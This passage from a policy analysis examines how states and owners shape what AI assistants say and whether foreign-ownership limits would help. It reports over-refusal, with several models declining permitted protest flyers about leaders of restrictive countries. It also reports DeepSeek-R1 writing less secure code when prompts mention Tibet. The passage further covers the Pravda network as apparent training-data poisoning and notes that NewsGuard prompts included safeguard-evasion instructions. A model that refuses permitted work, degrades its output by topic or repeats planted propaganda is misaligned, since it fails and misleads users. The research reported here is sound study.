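Other evidence shows that some of the censorship is in the weights. CEIAS describes a 2025 study, *R1dacted*, which ran DeepSeek-R1 from downloaded weights and still found censorship. The Qwen models that produced all those official descriptions were also open-weight. The findings are compatible, because a model can have a tendency too mild to distinguish it statistically from other developers' models, and its developer can add a much stricter filter on top. The balance may also differ between DeepSeek and Alibaba, or between versions.

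Whether the tendency passes to derivative models seems to depend on how a company makes them. One common method is distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers. According to Ko, *R1dacted* found that DeepSeek-R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that censorship did not carry over in a newer pair of models. CTGT, an American company, distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. The DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

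CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to transfer. One possible explanation is that it built its model for financial work. If a model learns to price options from DeepSeek's answers, its training data may not include any censored answers. A general-purpose assistant distilled from DeepSeek might still pick up the censorship. CTGT also sells distilled models, though it says the ones it ships to customers do not use Chinese models.

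### Removing the slant by retraining

Companies can also remove censorship on purpose. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two methods independent groups have used on DeepSeek-R1. One is to train the model further on factual answers to previously censored questions. The other is to find the weights most closely associated with censorship and edit or remove them. Both methods made the model refuse fewer political questions while largely preserving its ability to reason.

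This is good news for an American company that wants a cheap Chinese model without the politics, but the tests mostly measure refusals on topics already known to be sensitive. A developer can collect questions about Tiananmen and train the model on them. The developer is less likely to think of the Great Wall, or to notice that the model now answers a question about Xinjiang fluently and in the government's terms. Anyone who relies on retraining therefore also has to test for reframing, in more than one language. Users of a product built on the model can't easily run these tests themselves.

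### Models from other states

There is much less research on other governments' influence over their own developers. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes an audit that asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. The result it reports is again about a Chinese model, DeepSeek, which was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin talking points in several of its Russian answers. Chinese regulation probably doesn't explain why the model was more pro-Kremlin in Russian than in Ukrainian. Training text shaped by a state, which Waight and colleagues studied, is a more likely explanation.

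Liu and colleagues' experiment contains a small, incidental test of American models. Its "foreign" cities included Washington and Atlanta, so the American models were answering questions about political activity at home, and they refused none. The test covered only one kind of request and did not measure slant in the answers, but the American models showed no counterpart to the Chinese pattern.

Private owners can have sensitivities too. Arbabi and Kerschbaum cite press reports that xAI's Grok avoided or reframed claims about misinformation by people associated with the company. A Brazilian regulator would find much less evidence of direct state influence on American assistants than an American regulator can find on Chinese ones, and might have more reason to worry about the American assistants' owners.

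### Beyond China's own affairs

Most people outside China rarely ask about Tiananmen Square, so the claim that foreign control changes what assistants say (the first half of premise 3) would matter more to them if the effect extended to other subjects.

In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, on topics ranging from national cuisine to the treatment of political opponents. An AI judge scored how far material about China displaced material about the country in question. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party by the second sentence.

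About a third of Kimi's English answers on politically sensitive topics failed in this way, as did about a quarter of DeepSeek's. Kimi's rate was 69% on questions about how a country treats its political opposition. It made no difference whether the country was friendly to China. Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM failed much less often, except on questions about countries' policies towards Taiwan, where Qwen failed 86% of the time. On the ten most affected topics, the average failure rate across the four models was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin.

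All four models gave clean answers about cuisine, geography, education and most economic and technological subjects, except when the country was Taiwan. CEIAS ran each question only once, through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. But Liu and colleagues found a similar spillover with a different method. The Chinese-built models they tested refused 24% of requests about political activity in foreign democracies, while the American models refused none.

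The effects occasionally extend beyond politics. CEIAS cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Mentioning a politically sensitive context, such as use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50% for the same programming task.

The first half of premise 3 therefore has good support for Chinese-built models on subjects the Chinese government cares about, and reasonable support for some of those models on human rights and political opposition in any country. It has little support on cooking, coding and homework, which make up much of ordinary use. A Kenyan student who asks Kimi about her own country's opposition parties may get a worse answer because of Chinese rules, and she has less reason to expect this than someone who asks about Tiananmen.

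## State influence on models built elsewhere

A Chinese speaker in Vancouver might avoid Kimi because of its censorship and ask ChatGPT about Xi Jinping instead. The Chinese government has no authority over OpenAI, but it has a lot of control over what people publish in Chinese, and OpenAI's models learn from text on the web. Waight and colleagues investigated this kind of influence in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in 2026, and say that none is decisive on its own.

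### State text in the training data

The first study compared about 189 million Chinese web documents in CulturaX, a public dataset for training models, with two collections of what the researchers call state-coordinated media. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that they had traced to scripts from the central government, and the other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Two documents counted as a match if they shared so many five-word sequences that human readers usually suspected copying.

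About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked the websites of Chinese state media would still take in most of this text.

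OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of state text in their models. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether it could supply the rest. Versions of GPT and Claude closely matched the original wording of between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web. The models might have guessed some endings because official prose is formulaic, but by the researchers' measure the official phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones.

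The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data included very little Chinese, and trained it further on Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. State-controlled news that the government had not scripted had a weaker effect, and general Chinese web text had the weakest. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was "a democratic country".

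This experiment is good evidence that state text can cause a slant, but weaker evidence of how much slant it causes in ChatGPT. The scripted articles came at the end of Llama 2's training, and the most recent training text tends to influence a model most. Llama 2's training data also included little other Chinese text to counterbalance them.

### Different answers in different languages

If the slant comes from Chinese-language text, the same model should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. To test this, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing the language of the original question. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. When the researchers used an AI judge instead,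 the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and each company's larger model showed the bigger gap.

The pattern held for questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for text to use in a school essay or a work task. Any slant in those answers could reach readers who don't know that an assistant wrote the text.

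These percentages measure how often one answer is more favourable than the other, but not by how much, so a figure of 88% could reflect small differences in tone. Some of the gap may also have nothing to do with the state, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China for their own reasons. The Llama experiment partly addresses this objection, because scripted news moved the model more than ordinary Chinese text did. But it can't be used to work out how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from each source.

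The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its own language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages differed little, or the local ones were slightly more critical. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. But the models did not show the same pattern when asked in those languages about the United States or China, so they aren't simply more positive about everything in, say, Vietnamese.

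Most of these tests used models that companies have since retired, so the team repeated its main audits on newer ones. *Cross-National Audit* lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among them. The researchers report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the findings "hold steady". *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases from memory. Some of that increase may be due to an extra instruction the team gave the new models to continue the text directly.

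Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". Chinese officials scripted newspaper articles to influence readers, and the articles later became training data. The researchers expect governments to try to influence models on purpose now that assistants are popular. State media also have an advantage because they are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or try to keep AI companies from using their work.

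The state that influences a model's answers is often the user's own. A Vietnamese speaker who asks ChatGPT about Vietnam's leaders is using a foreign company's product, but the Vietnamese government probably has more influence on the slant of the answer than the US government does. For Chinese speakers in Canada or Taiwan, however, the influence comes from a foreign state. In the Llama experiment, scripted articles in mainland China's simplified characters also led to more favourable answers in Taiwan's traditional characters and, to a lesser extent, in Japanese.

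### Refusing to criticise foreign governments

Users who write in English may be affected as well. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from six developers for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five lack such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). All the requests came from Australia, where people may legally write such material about any of the ten places.

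On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of requests about the permissive ones. The table shows the rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Developer | Refused, restrictive places | Refused, permissive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 30% | 4% |
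| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google (US) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI (US) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet wrote all five flyers the researchers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and sometimes said that it didn't produce such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy to a user who appeared to be in Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reason for refusing is not reliable evidence of the actual cause.

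The Board says it can't determine the cause from the answers alone. The models may have picked up the pattern from their training text, or developers may have been cautious about the law. Developers may also have trained their models not to put protesters in danger, which would lead the models to refuse more often where governments imprison protesters, even if no government had asked for this. Of the answers advising against protest in the restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the permissive places. Whatever the cause, someone in Brisbane who wants to protest against the Saudi government gets less help than someone protesting against the British one.

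Two models refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, so developers can evidently avoid the pattern. The refusals also don't line up with the developer's country. For the restrictive places, the two Chinese models refused about as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and the model that refused most is American. A rule against Chinese ownership would not apply to that model. Meta funds the Board through a trust, and its Llama model was one of the ten tested, but the Board says Meta had no part in the research.

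### The Pravda network

Governments can also publish material aimed at AI models. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Publishing so much for so few readers suggests that the articles are meant for search engines and AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow whose false stories the network has spread, told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian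 narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, believes the network is probably also meant to get around sanctions on Russian news outlets. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network's material in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that X users attach to misleading posts.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 34% of 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and did neither in 18%. For example, six of the ten repeated the claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine. In 56 answers, the chatbots linked directly to Pravda articles containing false claims.

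A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each several times. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The two tests differed in several ways that could explain the gap:

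- NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts in the role of someone trying to produce misinformation, and some of these included instructions for evading the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues borrowed five of NewsGuard's prompts, but also asked about three well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked.
- NewsGuard included less popular chatbots, such as Pi and You.com's assistant. It didn't publish results for each chatbot, so nobody outside the company can check whether these account for the difference.
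- NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim.

Both tests used claims that the researchers already knew to be false, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see Russian falsehoods. NewsGuard's result is better read as a sign of how easily someone can get a chatbot to repeat such claims.

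Alyukov and colleagues also dispute that Russia has successfully manipulated the models. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions on which reputable outlets had published little or nothing, known as data voids. A chatbot that searches the web on such a question may find only the Pravda version. The researchers argue that a campaign aimed at these gaps would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas the network translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. Their argument about intent is reasonable, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps whether or not it aims to. The study's main practical lesson is that more reliable reporting on neglected subjects and clearer labels on the sources chatbots cite would help.

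### Sanctioned outlets in assistants' answers

The Pravda network may also be a smaller problem than the Russian outlets it copies. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The answers came from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five European languages. Of these, 18% cited Russian state media or sites with ties to Russian intelligence or influence operations, many of them under EU sanctions. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

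The assistants cited Russian sources in 11% of their answers to neutral questions and in 24% of their answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources and Gemini the fewest. An assistant may cite a Russian ministry just to report what Russia claims. But when researchers asked ChatGPT in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, it cited, alongside verified sources, an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted.

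More than three years after the EU banned RT, American assistants were still bringing its reporting to people in the EU. Maristany de las Casas asks the European Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots. Assistants may use RT partly because it is free. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), another Washington think tank, argues that this is why they often send users to state media. Many Western newspapers have paywalls, and most major ones block the programs that AI companies use to collect text, because the companies don't pay them.

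### Owners and governments at home

Domestic owners can shape a model's answers more directly than any foreign publisher can. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with, including some about left-wing violence, and how the model's tone soon changed. They also attribute Grok's sudden mentions of "white genocide" in South Africa to Musk's political agenda. xAI said an unauthorised change to Grok's software had caused them. On either account, someone inside an American company changed Grok's answers, and no foreign shareholder was involved.

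The US government has also tried to influence American models. Ball and Hackemann cite pressure from the Trump administration on technology companies to, for example, remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. This is a domestic dispute for Americans, but a Brazilian who uses ChatGPT is using an assistant whose developer is under pressure from a foreign government, which is what supporters of ownership limits fear from China. However, reports of pressure don't show how much the models' answers changed.

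### Whether direct control is worse

The fourth premise of the case for an ownership rule is that limiting foreign shareholding would reduce foreign influence on what assistants say. But the influence described here doesn't depend on shareholding. If Americans owned every share in OpenAI, its models would still learn from Chinese web pages and its search tool would still find RT. A rule that moved people from Kimi to ChatGPT would still expose them to any slant ChatGPT has picked up from such sources.

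A supporter of the rule could reply that it would be worth having even if it covered only direct control, because direct control is stronger. The evidence mostly supports this. Waight and colleagues compared Chinese-language answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and their AI judge rated DeepSeek's as more favourable to China on 99% of prompts. GPT-4o's Chinese answers already contain any slant it absorbed from the web, so DeepSeek's answers are slanted beyond that. Some of the difference may come from DeepSeek having trained on more Chinese text, but Pan and Xu found that a model's origin mattered more than the language of the question, which suggests that training text isn't the whole explanation.

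The Oversight Board also asked the models for yes-or-no opinions in English, such as whether a leader had done a good job or whether there were good reasons to protest. When the models gave an opinion about China's leaders and institutions, the share of favourable answers was as follows.

| Model | Favourable to China's authorities | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 56 |
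| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 31 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2% | 60 |

The samples are small and exclude refusals, but a gap of more than 80 points is hard to dismiss. The Board ran the DeepSeek models on Google's cloud service with the extra safety filters turned off, so these opinions came from the weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, and American hosting did not remove them. Claude Sonnet refused more requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive states than any other model in the earlier table. When it did give an opinion, it was among the least favourable to China, so its refusals don't look like sympathy for Beijing.

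The gap between Chinese and English answers is a poor way to compare direct and indirect influence. *Cross-Model Audit* notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro favours China in both languages, so its gap is small even though its slant is large. The newer version of the 37-country audit also leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the audit excludes much of what may be evidence of direct control.

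Direct control may be harder to correct, though this is less clear. A developer outside China can filter out state text, compare its model's answers across languages and block RT from its search results. A Chinese developer must follow Chinese rules in its home market, and companies that build on its models inherit the results. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models "struggled to remove" the official guidance in them, although other groups have had some success in reducing refusals.

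Ball and Hackemann rank changes to a model's original training data as the deepest kind, because a model can't produce information missing from that data unless someone supplies it later. Further training has a shallower effect, and a hidden instruction like the one that may have misdirected Grok is the easiest to reverse. Censorship of the Chinese web is therefore hard to correct for, even when a developer wants to, because filtering out official articles doesn't replace the critical ones that censorship kept people from publishing.

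Switching from DeepSeek to ChatGPT would probably still make a large difference to the answers the Chinese speaker in Vancouver gets about China's leaders. Asking ChatGPT in English would probably reduce the slant further, and the part of the slant that comes from asking in Chinese would be the same whoever owned OpenAI.

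## What an ownership limit would catch and what it would miss

An ownership limit can't stop influence that comes through the web, but it could still be worth having if it removed much of the rest. One way to test this fourth premise is to draft a simple rule and apply it to real products.

Suppose the United States required a company to get a regulator's approval if it offered an assistant with more than a million monthly users in the country and foreigners held more than 25% of its shares or votes. The percentage comes from the FCC's benchmark for broadcasters and the number of users from the TikTok law. Suppose also that every assistant discussed here has enough users to qualify. This may overstate how many the rule would catch, since some Chinese apps may have too few American users.

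### Chinese models in Chinese and American hands

The DeepSeek app is the easiest case for an ownership limit. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and is based in China, so the rule would apply unless Americans somehow owned three quarters of it. The app is also directly exposed to a foreign state, because its developer must follow Chinese content rules at home and runs both the model and the filter that blocks some answers.

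The rule doesn't apply when an American company runs DeepSeek's model. Amazon and Google have hosted copies. People who use those copies avoid DeepSeek's filter and its servers in China, but they still get the tendencies in the weights, as the Oversight Board's test on Google's cloud showed. Hosts also sell mainly to programmers, so a host with a few thousand customers would fall below the user threshold even if those customers' products reached millions of people.

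Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, is further from its Chinese origins. Cursor launched it without mentioning Moonshot's Kimi, the model it was built on, and confirmed the connection after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to build the finished product. That share is a poor measure of how much of the base model remains, because Cursor's own training concentrated on code, and training a model to fix bugs is unlikely to change what it has learned about Taiwan.

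In the post that Willison reproduces, Moonshot described its relationship with Cursor as an "authorized commercial partnership". The rule counts shares and votes, so a partnership wouldn't trigger it. Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen in its service agent wouldn't trigger it either. Airbnb had explained publicly that Qwen was "fast and cheap", and two committee chairmen quote the remark in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Airbnb says its American providers keep "data and operations separate and protected", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*.

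The rule would therefore miss both products, though the harm may be small. Airbnb's agent handles requests such as refunds, so travellers are unlikely to ask it about Xi Jinping. Programmers have more reason to worry, because CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure. That finding may not apply to Composer 2, which is a different model.

### Foreign money in American developers

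Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Both are American companies, so neither stake would count towards the limit.

The known foreign stakes are much smaller. GIC, a Singaporean state fund, owns about 1%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that also owns part of TikTok's American joint venture, gained about $20 billion from the listing, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and several other companies together bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the listing price, including about $10 billion bought by Google. Qatar's state fund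 has invested more than once, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

MGX's and TSMC's stakes can be estimated from the share price. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the total, so Anthropic has about 13.3 billion shares, worth $1.1 trillion at the listing price of $83. MGX's gain is just under 2% of that value, and its stake must be slightly larger because the gain excludes what it paid. TSMC could have bought at most the $16 billion of shares that Google left, about 1.5% of the company.

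| Foreign investor in Anthropic | Share of the company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | About 1% | Press report |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | About 2% | Estimate from its gain |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | At most 1.5% | Estimate from the private sale |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Unknown | No figure |
| Total without Qatar | At most about 4.5% | Sum |

If foreigners had also bought every share in the $81.3 billion public offering, they would have added about seven percentage points to foreign ownership. Qatar and any other foreign investors would then need to own another 13% to take Anthropic over the limit, which seems unlikely.

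Anthropic is probably even further from the limit on votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a single special share gives the company's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. Owners of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9%, so foreigners would have to own half of the ordinary shares to cast 25% of the votes. But the filing describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust has no vote on most other matters. If a foreign government gained influence over the trustees, the shares and votes counted under the rule would not change.

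OpenAI has a much larger foreign shareholder, the Japanese company SoftBank, which owned about 13% after finishing a $30 billion investment in October, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), but its percentage isn't public.

The terms of the round give a rough upper bound on foreign ownership. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion before the new money. The round added $122 billion, bringing the value to $852 billion, so OpenAI sold about 14% of the company. SoftBank bought 3.5% for $30 billion, and other investors bought just under 11%. If all the other investors had been foreign, total foreign ownership would be about 24%, plus any foreign stakes from earlier rounds. The true figure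 is probably much lower, because Americans also invested in the round. In October, SoftBank and MGX were discussing another round of about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). OpenAI would sell only about 2% more in that round.

MGX also invested in xAI, the developer of Grok, in January 2026. xAI then merged with SpaceX, leaving MGX with a smaller percentage of a much larger rocket and satellite company. Suppose Americans own 73% of a different developer, a Japanese company owns 10%, an Abu Dhabi state fund owns 9%, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar own 4% each. The foreign total is 27%, which is over the limit, so the developer needs approval. If the Japanese company sells a quarter of its stake to an American, the total falls to 24.5% and the developer no longer needs approval, although the three state funds still own as much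 as before.

The rule would treat these four investors as a bloc, but they have no obvious reason to act together. No public evidence shows that a Gulf, Japanese or Singaporean shareholder has changed what an American assistant tells people. Applying the rule to OpenAI or the invented developer would be a false positive on present evidence.

An investor can also have influence that doesn't come from its shares. Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic, but Anthropic has promised to buy at least $231 billion of computing from them over the next decade. Lichtenberg reported that sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, including Microsoft's, made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A foreign company in Amazon's position would have a lot of leverage even if it owned no shares. This is a realistic concern for a country that depends on foreign computing, because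 MGX invests in data centres as well as in AI developers.

### Mistral, and an American assistant that cites RT

Mistral would clearly need approval under an American rule because it is a French company with French founders, yet there is little evidence that the French government influences its answers. Mistral Large 3 did score below a Chinese model on Ko's questions about Taiwan, but Ko's marking penalised neutral answers, and French ownership doesn't explain the result.

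Mistral might need approval in France too. Suppose, again with invented figures, that French investors own 55% of a developer like Mistral, other Europeans 15% and Americans 30%. Even if a French rule treated all EU investors as domestic, 30% of the company would count as foreign-owned. European developers often need American capital to compete, so a French rule meant to protect the country from foreign assistants could delay the main domestic alternative.

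The last case is an American-owned assistant that repeats foreign state media. ChatGPT was among the assistants that cited Russian sources in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests. Those citations are unrelated to SoftBank's 13% stake, and OpenAI could remove them by changing its search tool without changing its shareholders.

| Case | Caught by the 25% rule | Exposed to foreign state influence |
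|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek app | Yes | Yes, through Chinese law and the developer's filter |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American host | No | Partly, through training |
| Composer 2 and Airbnb's agent | No | Possibly, but few users ask about politics |
| American developer with foreign investors | Anthropic and OpenAI probably not, the invented developer yes | No public evidence of influence through shares |
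| Mistral | Yes | Little evidence |
| American assistant that cites foreign state media | No | Yes, through the web |

An ownership limit would catch the DeepSeek app, as intended. Its clearest false positive would be Mistral, and its clearest misses would be DeepSeek's model on American servers and the American assistant that cites Russian media. It would also miss Composer 2 and Airbnb's agent, but those misses are less serious.

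Lowering the ownership limit wouldn't help. At 10%, the rule would cover OpenAI because of SoftBank's stake, but it would still miss Airbnb's agent, since the Chinese influence there comes from the model, not from Airbnb's shareholders.

A false positive wouldn't automatically remove a product, because the regulator could approve the foreign stake, as the FCC did for Paramount. Waiting for approval could still be expensive for AI developers, which raise money often. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion in May, and listed its shares in November. A company close to the limit would need advance approval for its investors or a new review before each funding round.

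### Limiting the rule to adversary states

The TikTok law avoids many of these false positives by counting only foreign adversaries. A similar rule for assistants could keep that law's three tests of adversary control (a base in an adversary country, a 20% stake or the power to direct the company) but drop its requirement that users can share content with each other.

This rule would still apply to the DeepSeek app, but not to Mistral, OpenAI or the invented developer, because France, Japan, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates aren't on the list. It would miss the same products as the 25% rule, because DeepSeek's shareholders don't matter when Google runs DeepSeek's model, and Moonshot's partnership with Cursor, an American company, doesn't let Moonshot direct it.

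The narrower rule would also introduce some errors. A Gulf state fund could buy 60% of an American developer's shares and votes without approval. If it then pressed managers to soften answers about its government, the rule would miss direct state influence that the 25% benchmark would have brought under review. An owner could also stay under the 20% threshold easily, as ByteDance did when it kept 19.9% of TikTok's American business. Or a company could move abroad, as Manus did, and the regulator would then have to prove who still directs it.

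An ownership limit would also produce a new kind of false positive. If a Chinese company offered Americans a mathematics tutor that ran on Meta's Llama, the rule would apply even though the model was American and pupils were asking about fractions. The government might still object to a Chinese company holding children's data, but that concern, which was also an argument for the TikTok law, doesn't depend on whether the tutor's answers are slanted.

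### Judging a model by its origin

A third version would apply to any assistant that used a model from an adversary country, or a derivative of such a model, whoever owned or ran the product. The bill from Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi would limit federal agencies' use of AI in a similar way. This version would finally cover assistants that run DeepSeek's weights on American servers, as well as Composer 2 and Airbnb's agent.

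| Case | Adversary-control rule | Origin rule |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek app | Applies | Applies |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American host | Misses it | Applies |
| Composer 2 and Airbnb's agent | Misses them | Applies, though the harm may be small |
| American developer with foreign investors | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Mistral | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| American assistant that cites foreign state media | Misses it | Misses it |

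The origin rule looks best in the table, but it would also apply to models that may no longer have the slant, such as Thomson Reuters' retrained Qwen and CTGT's distilled model. A regulator could exempt models that pass a test, but it would then be judging their answers, and the origin rule would only determine which companies had to have their models tested.

A legislature would also have to decide when a model built on a Chinese one no longer counts as Chinese. If the law exempted models for which the Chinese base accounted for less than 30% of the computing power used in training, Composer 2 would be exempt, by Cursor's figures. Other companies could qualify by paying for more training, even if it didn't change their models' answers about China.

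Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, makes it harder to decide which country a model comes from. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, American officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. If they did, and if a model trained this way counts as a derivative, some Chinese models are partly American.

An origin rule alone would also have a gap that the other two don't. If ByteDance bought an American developer, the developer's model would still be American in origin, but ByteDance could then change the model's answers. A country could close that gap by applying the control and origin tests together. The combined rule would reach every Chinese model among the six cases. But it would go well beyond the broadcasting precedent, because it would restrict what an American company may put in its own product, while Section 310 doesn't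 stop a station from buying foreign programmes.

### How widely companies use Chinese models

In the United States, most people who use Chinese models seem to do so through non-Chinese apps, which makes the gaps in an ownership limit matter more. Kimi, a Chinese app, had 86,000 downloads in the week after a major release, which is few compared with the number of customers a company like Airbnb has.

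The House chairmen wrote in April 2026 that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because nobody has a full count of AI workloads, but OpenRouter's October ranking, with Chinese models in the top three places, also suggests that they are widely used. Two American executives, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI startup Lindy, have openly promoted the models as a way to cut costs, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*.

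A 30% share of workloads is better evidence of commercial dependence than of influence on public opinion, because it doesn't measure the share of political conversations. A coding agent can use more computing in an afternoon than a student asking history questions uses in a year, and few of its tokens concern anything a censor cares about. The 30% share does suggest that a rule about shareholders would leave most American use of Chinese models untouched.

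### Enforcing each rule

Broadcasters need a licence, so the FCC already knows which stations exist and can withhold the licence if they don't comply. AI assistants can launch without one, so a regulator would first have to find out which assistants had a million users and who owned them. A developer in Hangzhou has little reason to answer its questions.

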